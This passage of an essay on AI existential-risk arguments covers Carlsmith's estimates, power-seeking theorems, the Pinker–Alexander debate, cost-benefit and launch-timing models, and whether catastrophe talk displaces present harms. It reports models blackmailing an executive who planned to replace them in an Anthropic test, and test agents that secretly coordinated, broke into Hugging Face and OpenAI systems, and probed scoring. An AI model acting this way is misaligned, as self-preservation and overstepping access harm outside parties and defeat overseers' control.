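| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running total | Result if this step were certain |
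|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford powerful AI agents | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
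| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Being certain of any one step raises the result to 13 per cent at most, but doubting one can lower it almost to zero. Someone who puts the difficulty of alignment at 4 per cent, instead of Carlsmith's 40 per cent, gets 0.5 per cent overall, and someone who is nearly sure that alignment is easy hardly needs the rest of the table. Carlsmith himself had raised his total to more than 10 per cent by 2022. Among his report's reviewers, Nate Soares put the risk at 77 per cent or more and Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent, nearly four million times lower. Dividing the argument into steps made it easier to see where they disagreed, but did not settle the disagreement.

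Splitting a judgement into steps can also push the answer too low. Suppose someone thinks AI is either dangerous, with each of six steps 90 per cent likely, or fairly harmless, with each step 10 per cent likely, and finds both equally plausible. Averaging the two gives each step 50 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 per cent. The correct answer is about 27 per cent, because in the dangerous case all six steps are likely together. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities avoid this mistake in principle, but in practice it takes some discipline to imagine that the first five steps have already happened and then judge the sixth afresh. His list also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to start a pandemic.

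### Whether powerful machines would seek power

Carlsmith's steps about alignment and power-seeking depend heavily on the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's 2012 version, certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. A machine with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of making paper clips could both use money and computers, and neither could achieve its goal after somebody switched it off.

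Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore seek it by any means. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that agents will want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and thinks its leading defences fail.

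Defenders can answer that he asks them to prove more than they need to. He attributes to them a claim about "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith's argument requires only that some misaligned systems seek power. If companies run millions of agents, a rare fault might be enough. But a few rogue agents would have to overcome all the agents still working for people, as well as the people themselves, so anyone who relies on rare faults should assign a lower probability to the problem growing into a complete takeover.

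The usual informal argument that AI will have dangerous goals is that training goes wrong. Engineers reward something slightly different from what they want, as when researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Or the agent learns a goal that works only in training, as when an agent that had practised opening chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

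Thorstad's example is weak evidence because it relies on moral understanding to guarantee good behaviour, and a model can describe the right action in conversation but do something else when it has a task to complete. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave sixteen models control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was wrong before they sent the message. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the 96 per cent figure does not indicate how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The experiment does show that a model can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it.

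Other defenders have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), define the power an agent has in a situation *s* as

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V**(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V** is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, *γ* sets how much later rewards count, and E takes the average over the goals the agent might have. An agent has power when it could do well whatever its goal. Their theorems imply that keeping options open is best for most goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room and settle in any of three states. Across all possible orderings of the four states' rewards, the best state is in the room three times out of four. With 99 states in the room, avoiding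 shutdown is best for 99 per cent of the possible goals.

Thorstad points out that power in this sense is harmless in itself, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. He also thinks the same counting argument would support implausible conclusions. He replaces the shutdown state with a large set of connected states he calls Dreamland, where the agent does nothing but count sheep and which it can never leave. With 297 states in Dreamland and three in the room, the agent would prefer Dreamland under 99 per cent of possible goals, so engineers could make almost any agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. A defender might reply that a clever agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. That is sensible, but it abandons the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

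Thorstad's best objection is that agents do not get their goals at random. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Someone else could have the reverse values, but it does not follow that Thorstad nearly became that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her does not make him any more likely to do wrong.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind had tried to address this problem in 2023. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and proved that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But their proof assumes that the agent ends up with one of those goals at random, and Thorstad argues that good training makes some goals far more likely than others. Turner himself argued in 2024 that results about optimal behaviour reveal little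 about the behaviour that training produces.

Nobody has proved that advanced agents will seek catastrophic power, and people who give high estimates rely on a judgement about how training will go. But Thorstad's criticisms do not support a figure like 0.00002 per cent either, because that would require a separate argument that training will almost certainly go well.

### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known public argument about these estimates in 2026 was mostly about the nature of intelligence, not the estimates themselves. On 20 September Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers debates a spectator sport, and he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He mainly objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through people to an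 all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied in his own open letter that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He answered the point that intelligence has many dimensions by noting that size does too, and that a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He listed occasions since 2019 when Pinker had doubted that the models would get much better. He also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores.

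Alexander has the stronger argument. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of Pinker's letter, reports that Pinker admits he underestimated both how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. Pinker is still right that a machine cannot learn the result of an experiment by reasoning alone, which may slow a takeover, but a machine can be dangerous without being omniscient.

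The debate about intelligence bears mainly on whether people can build powerful agents at all. Even if that step were certain, the probability of catastrophe in Carlsmith's calculation would rise only from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. The steps that could change the total most concern alignment and control, where the evidence is thinner.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at one in three and at one in five. The first estimate dates from 2023 and the second from June 2026, so his estimate fell while the models were improving. He may have had good reasons, but neither number follows from the superiority of GPT-6. Robbins (2026), in the parody *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, attributes to Pinker the phrase "moods with decimal points". The phrase is unkind, but a gap of 13 percentage points between one man's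 estimates suggests that the exact figures are not worth arguing over.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that it believed were isolated from one another. According to METR's independent investigation, published in August, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, adds that they broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face contacted it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them that day. Mounk writes that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR's investigators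 thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

The incident shows that large numbers of agents can act well outside the scope their operators have authorised. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses another case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model that, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. When El Louadi wrote "None observed" beside misaligned superintelligence in November 2025, he could also have said that no capable agents had attacked an outside company on their own initiative. That is no longer true, although none of the agents involved was superintelligent.

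The July attack also weakens one of Thorstad's replies. He says that no known example of an agent learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and that many examples involve very simple systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were among the most capable in existence, and they sought access to other people's computers to understand a test, which is a clear case of pursuing power as a means to something else. But it was a limited kind of power. The test was about hacking, so the agents' work involved breaking into systems, and their mistake was about whose systems they were allowed to attack. The agents were also in contact with one another, so the 700 were not independent decisions.

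People have only partly tested whether agents could cause damage on a national scale. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the hackers got into a small number of their targets. People chose the targets in that case, unlike in July. A combination of the two would be worse than either, and it is reasonable to expect that it would cause serious harm. But nobody can decisively test this on a working power grid, so estimates of the largest losses still involve a good deal of extrapolation.

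Korman concludes that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. Pinker's list of serious risks is similar: bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents. They are right that preventing the next break-in doesn't require anyone to believe that AI threatens extinction. But the faults in isolation and monitoring that allow break-ins would matter whether the agents were clumsy or superhuman, so a company that fixes them is also doing some of what people who fear extinction want.

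The claim that AI could end humanity remains an inference. In the scenario Pinker quotes from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped to write, a machine covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, kills most people with biological weapons and hunts the survivors with drones. Such a machine would need an economy that could run without people. The July agents had no such economy, and depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off once it knew what was happening. In Robbins's parody, Pinker treats this dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, and Alexander expects people to give up that safeguard. This is a better subject for disagreement than the meaning of intelligence, because people can observe whether the dependence changes. If companies begin to hand power stations, chip factories and laboratories to AI systems that nobody can easily remove, the safeguard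 will be disappearing.

How much the July attack should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in a world that is not. If it was twice as likely, someone who began at 20 per cent should now estimate 33 per cent, and someone who began at 0.38 per cent should now estimate about 0.76 per cent. The ratio of two is invented, and a sceptic could argue that it is close to one, since most people would also expect early agents to commit clumsy break-ins in a world where engineers go on to fix the problem.

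## Costs and benefits counted only for people alive today

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent, and gives no weight to people not yet born, might still want a government to spend a lot on reducing that risk. Governments already pay to reduce small risks of death, for example by putting barriers on motorways, and they have a standard method for deciding how much to spend. If AI safety work passes the same test, it can be justified without longtermism. But the method also counts the costs of restricting AI, so people who want faster AI development can use it too.

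### The price of a small risk

The method starts from the value of a statistical life, the total that people will pay for risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at how much more employers pay for dangerous work.

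A simple version of the argument takes 340 million Americans, values each statistical life at $10 million, and supposes that some policy lowers the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points:

340 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion.

That is 340,000 expected deaths prevented, or $10,000 of benefit for each American, with no future generations in the sum.

Shulman and Thornley make the argument with more cautious figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying if one occurred. They also discount the benefits, because these come after the money is spent.

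| | Cautious figures | Figures they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate per year | 7% | 3% |
| Value of the cut to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. The programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test on the cautious figures even if people born later are not counted.

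The assumed reduction in risk matters far more than the other inputs. Officials' values for a statistical life range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, a factor of less than three, whereas estimates of the risk from AI differ by factors of thousands. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. This makes the claim easier to understand, but it isn't evidence for it. Toby Ord's estimates, which they start from, imply a total risk of 1.85 per cent over the decade, so the programme would have to remove about one-eighteenth of it. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent a decade if spread evenly. On that estimate, no AI policy could reduce the risk of extinction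 by 0.1 points in ten years.

Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion of spending, of which about $300 billion would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI. They point out that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they prevented no outbreak worse than COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A critic could therefore accept nearly the whole budget and still think the AI spending is a waste.

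But the AI spending is cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test by itself. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures for everything except the size of the risk reduction, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points. Even someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate would only need to believe that the money could remove about 3 per cent of the risk. This is a good answer to critics who say that funding AI safety research makes sense only to longtermists.

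Other critics object to the price put on each life. The American judge Richard Posner, writing about the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, thought that people demand disproportionately little compensation for minuscule risks, so he valued each life at $50,000. That would reduce the $3.4 trillion to $17 billion. His reason does not apply here, because a one in 1,000 cut in risk is larger than the one in 10,000 that economists usually study. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the accelerator dispute, rejects going from a price for one person to a price for everybody, on the ground that "Dead is dead." Pricing the certain death of all Americans at $3.4 quadrillion would be meaningless, because nobody could pay it, but the cost-benefit calculation needs only the amount each person would pay for their own small gain in safety. That amount is $10,000, which is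 still a lot for a poor family.

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept this test as a limit on what they ask governments to do, in private as well as in public. They acknowledge that a government acting on strong longtermism might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and regulate so cautiously that people missed out on cures. They argue that voters would reject such policies and that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay for extra precautions. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation.

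### How much of a country's income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) also leaves out future generations but reaches much larger sums. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans lost about 4 per cent of GDP by limiting their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He admits there is little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

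Jones's main example has a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In his model, people weigh consumption now against a better chance of survival, and the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, the best choice is 8.3 per cent. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he considers.

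These shares look much too high on Jones's own figures. After allowing for age and discounting, he values a life at about 120 years' consumption, so removing the entire half-point of risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, however, costs nearly 1.6 years' GDP. The model seems to count a decade of spending as a single year's. If each year's spending counts in full, even the first and most effective dollar returns only about 40 cents.

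Jones's estimate of what safety is worth does not have this problem. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for a decade adds up to a tenth of one year's GDP, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. In the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and it is hard to say how AI safety researchers would spend that much. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

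### What a year's delay costs

Research money competes with other public spending, but a delay also withholds any good the technology would have done. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen claims that any deceleration of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He may well be right that people will die, but he is wrong to call it murder. Patients also die while regulators wait for drug trials to finish, and those regulators are not murderers. Most people accept the wait because some drugs turn out to be dangerous.

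About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent 10 per cent of those deaths, every year from its arrival onwards, and a government delays it by a year. The benefit then starts a year later, at a cost of six million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than

6 million / 8.2 billion = 0.07 percentage points.

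The threshold moves in proportion to the share of deaths that AI would prevent.

| Share of yearly deaths prevented | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60,000 | 0.0007 points |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points |

How hard it is for a year's delay to lower the risk by 0.07 percentage points depends on the initial risk. If that is 5 per cent, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the delay has to remove about a seventieth of it. If it is 0.38 per cent, the delay has to remove nearly a fifth, which would take an unusually productive year of safety research.

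The calculation also counts all deaths equally. Extinction would shorten people's lives by about forty years on average, while medicine often saves people who are already old. If people whose deaths AI prevented lived ten more years, counting years instead of deaths would lower the threshold from 0.07 to about 0.02 points. If AI could halt ageing, each person who died during the delay might lose centuries of life, and the threshold would rise.

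The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the little evidence available suggests a lower one for the next few years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is generally hopeful about what AI could do for medicine, but he doubts that systems just short of artificial general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A pause in training new models would also let doctors keep using existing ones, so the calculation should include only the additional benefit of newer models. Andreessen's claim is therefore a weak objection to delaying next year's model by a few months, but a stronger one to a long or permanent ban, which could forfeit whatever superintelligence might eventually do for medicine.

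The safety benefit of delay is no better supported. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction, and a badly designed delay might raise it. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen, including that development might move to less scrupulous countries or to the military, or that computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. If a government forgoes a 1 per cent fall in deaths for a delay that doesn't reduce the risk, 600,000 people die who would otherwise have lived.

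### Riches, longer lives and acceptable risk

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop it. In his model, AI might raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but it might also kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from being richer. Jones later noted his surprise that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

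The values in Jones's 2025 paper imply that a year of life is worth about 4.5 times what an average person consumes in it. Suppose AI made everyone ten times richer overnight and changed nothing else. If each tenfold rise in income adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should accept up to a 34 per cent risk of death for that gain, and up to 51 per cent to become a hundred times richer. But the paper's model assumes that the benefit of extra money falls off faster. Even unlimited wealth would then make a year of life only 22 per cent better than it is now, and nobody should accept more than an 18 per cent risk of death to get it.

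Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income. Someone who cared only about their expected number of good years could rationally accept a risk of death of up to 50 per cent to double the good years they have left. So the economic boom that investors promise is a weaker reason for haste than the prospect of medical advances.

Small changes to such models can also reverse their conclusions. Houlden extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) to find the best length for a pause. He later found that an error in his code had caused it to miss better solutions. In the corrected version, a pause is optimal in some cases.

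### Bostrom on when to launch

In 2003 Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. In his 2026 paper, he leaves out future generations and mostly recommends waiting months or a few years. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die anyway.

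His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have forty years left on average without it. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

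or whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only twenty years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Both figures are startling, but they assume that the only alternative is never to build it.

In the second model people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly chance of dying now (1/40) and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

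*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. At first, each month of waiting removes more risk than it costs in ordinary deaths. As the remaining risk shrinks, so does the gain from another month, and people should launch when the two are equal. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, that happens after about eight months.

The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on the assumptions. "Discounting" here means valuing each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before.

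| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 10% a year | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| The same, with discounting | Launch now | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years |
| Risk never falls | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| Risk never falls, with discounting | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |

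In the last two rows, where the risk is 50 per cent, a 3 per cent discount rate changes the advice from launching now to never launching. Someone who cares only about living people can therefore support either acceleration or a permanent ban, depending on inputs that nobody can measure well. Discounting favours caution because most of the promised years are centuries away, while people killed in a failed launch would lose the years just ahead of them.

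Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore recommends moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then, in many cases, pausing briefly before full deployment. In a typical version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve. This is plausible, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a system can do damage before it is deployed. In the model, death rates also fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Clinical trials and slow distribution would delay a superintelligence's cures too, at least at first, so waiting would do less harm than the model implies.

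Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, considers the case for acceleration in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and writes that the race to superintelligence affects his chances of living to 65. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy and covers only one of the perspectives that matter. A critic in the paper's online discussion replied that people will quote it in favour of speed anyway, and that it leaves out much of what living people value, such as their children's lives and the world's survival. This second objection does not depend on longtermism, since a grandmother may want the world to outlast her without having any view about how many people should live in it.

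### Who gains and who consents

Averages also hide differences between people. Suppose superintelligence would give everyone twenty more years. Someone with ten years left would gain from a launch if the risk were below 67 per cent, but someone with sixty years left would gain only if it were below 25 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people, and he thinks giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. That seems right for patients whom only a new treatment could save. It is less convincing for poor people in general, because the model assumes the benefits would reach them, and many already die of diseases that cheap existing medicine can prevent.

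Average life expectancy can rise even when most people are certain to lose years of life. If a launch killed nine-tenths of humanity and the rest lived another 1,400 years, the average remaining life would be 140 years, more than three times today's forty. Bostrom notes that the risk in his simple model can equally represent the share of people who die, so this outcome counts as an improvement in the model, although almost nobody would consider it one.

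The surgical comparison also leaves out consent. Heart patients can refuse their own operations, but a company that launched a dangerous superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had said no. The people making that decision may also be unusually willing to gamble. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational bet for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

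Economists estimate the value of a statistical life partly from the extra wages workers accept for dangerous jobs, so it doesn't establish what risks others may impose on them without compensation. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit calculation has a milder version of this problem, because taxpayers who think the danger is imaginary would have to pay for the programme. But they would lose only money, and democracies routinely make people pay for things they voted against.

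A mandatory delay imposes a heavier burden, because patients who want a new treatment do not consent to waiting for it, and some of them would die before it arrived. That is a strong reason to let patients choose when the danger falls only on them, as with most experimental drugs. It is a much weaker reason when the same decision could kill people who never agreed to the risk. A government could reduce the conflict by allowing narrow medical systems while delaying general ones, if the narrow systems could do most of the useful work without the general ones.

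## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces present harms

Deaths among patients waiting for a delayed medicine are one kind of present harm, but many critics are more concerned about the people whom AI systems and the companies behind them already hurt. Their displacement claim is that attention to catastrophe takes attention, money or legislation away from those people. Defenders usually answer that a society can worry about both at once. Either side could be right, but neither has often tested its claim.

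Two cases illustrate the present harms that critics have in mind. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In the second case, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these totals from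 a sample of 20,000 images.

### The critics' case

In the Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruism was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. This is a more serious charge than distraction. People who feared dangerous AI helped found and fund the laboratories that now compete to build it, so on her account they overlooked present harms and also helped cause them.

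The charge that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the costs and biases of large language models, replied through her research institute (DAIR 2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. That is an exaggeration, since they also welcomed the letter's proposals for watermarking, which would help people recognise synthetic media. They are more persuasive when they propose that companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and that content moderators, artists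 and gig workers have a say in the rules.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary criticizes longtermists for a habit they inherit from effective altruism, that of scoring separate interventions by the wellbeing each produces. In her view, someone who reasons this way sees suffering as a quantity to reduce and never asks which institutions keep producing it. She thinks injustices such as racism can be understood only through their history, which an impartial calculation leaves out. She adds that the habit suits rich donors, who can see themselves as humanity's rescuers without anyone questioning how they made their money.

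Some effective altruists reply that nothing in principle stops them from evaluating a protest movement as they would a vaccine. The case of the hospital software partly supports both sides. Researchers discovered the bias by counting, the kind of method Crary distrusts. But the software's designers also had plenty of numbers, and they chose cost as a measure of sickness without considering why hospitals spend less on some patients than on others.

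AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes a more moderate line. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, and they accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this stops being possible once somebody multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by endless future generations, because no present harm can match the result. Their objection holds for strong longtermists who accept that calculation, but not for people who fear a catastrophe within a decade and count only those now alive.

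Loi and colleagues also suspect that companies like talking about extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits. If the machines stay under control, business goes on, and if everyone dies, profits no longer matter. This was a shrewd observation in September 2025, but it doesn't fit the events of the following year well. OpenAI shelved a model because it had acted outside its authorised scope in tests, and a company loses money when it cannot sell its newest model.

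Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has argued for years that alarm about AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. In a 2023 Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Geoffrey Hinton's alarm a distraction from more pressing threats. By 2025 she was using the language of catastrophe to describe a present danger. *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) reports her view that software agents with access to people's devices could make private communication impossible. El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026) reports that she still regards warnings of machines turning on humanity as unscientific and considers careless use of the technology the more immediate danger.

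Military AI is the critics' example that is hardest to dismiss, because the machines do what their owners want. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites reporting that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza. It argues that talk of losing control of AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that follows orders. Whittaker links an American missile strike on a school in Iran in 2026 to Maven, a targeting project that she and thousands of colleagues opposed when they worked at Google. Palantir, which took over the contract, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The US military had not released its findings when El Mostrador published its article in October.

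Calling concern about catastrophe a "distraction" assumes that the catastrophe is very unlikely, because attention to a real danger is not a distraction even if it leaves less for other things. Crary (2026) defends that assumption in an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, by saying it is unclear why language models should ever become agents. Three months later, about 700 language-model agents attacked Hugging Face. She uses a demanding sense of agency, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Those agents may well have lacked that ability, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

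Whether catastrophe deserves attention is a separate question from whether it draws attention away from present harms. Displacement could occur in what the public worries about, what journalists and politicians discuss, where money goes and what laws cover. Evidence about one of these is not reliable evidence about the others.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper in PNAS by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. It reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods beforehand so that any later changes would be visible. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate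 effects on society or promoted its benefits.

The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. If reading about extinction crowded out concern about bias or misinformation, experiments of this size should have had a good chance of detecting it.

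But participants in the survey experiment read only a few headlines before answering questions, whereas Americans in September 2026 heard about extinction for weeks. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data well before then, so they could not have measured the effects of those weeks. David Shor, a data scientist quoted in The Nation, found that 64 per cent of voters think it somewhat or very likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. His figure doesn't show whether those voters have stopped worrying about anything else.

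Survey participants can also be very worried about two dangers at once. Displacement is more likely in news coverage and committee work, because editors have to choose what goes on the front page and committees have to choose how to spend limited time.

### News and politics

In late 2023 someone who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety camp examined how that spring's surge of interest in extinction had affected attention to other AI concerns. The analysis used Google searches from January 2022 onwards and allowed for growing interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 of a standard deviation. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, rose by 0.4. Searches for copyright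 fell by 0.3, and most of the other effects were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Critics such as Bender and Whittaker also gained followers on X faster than before.

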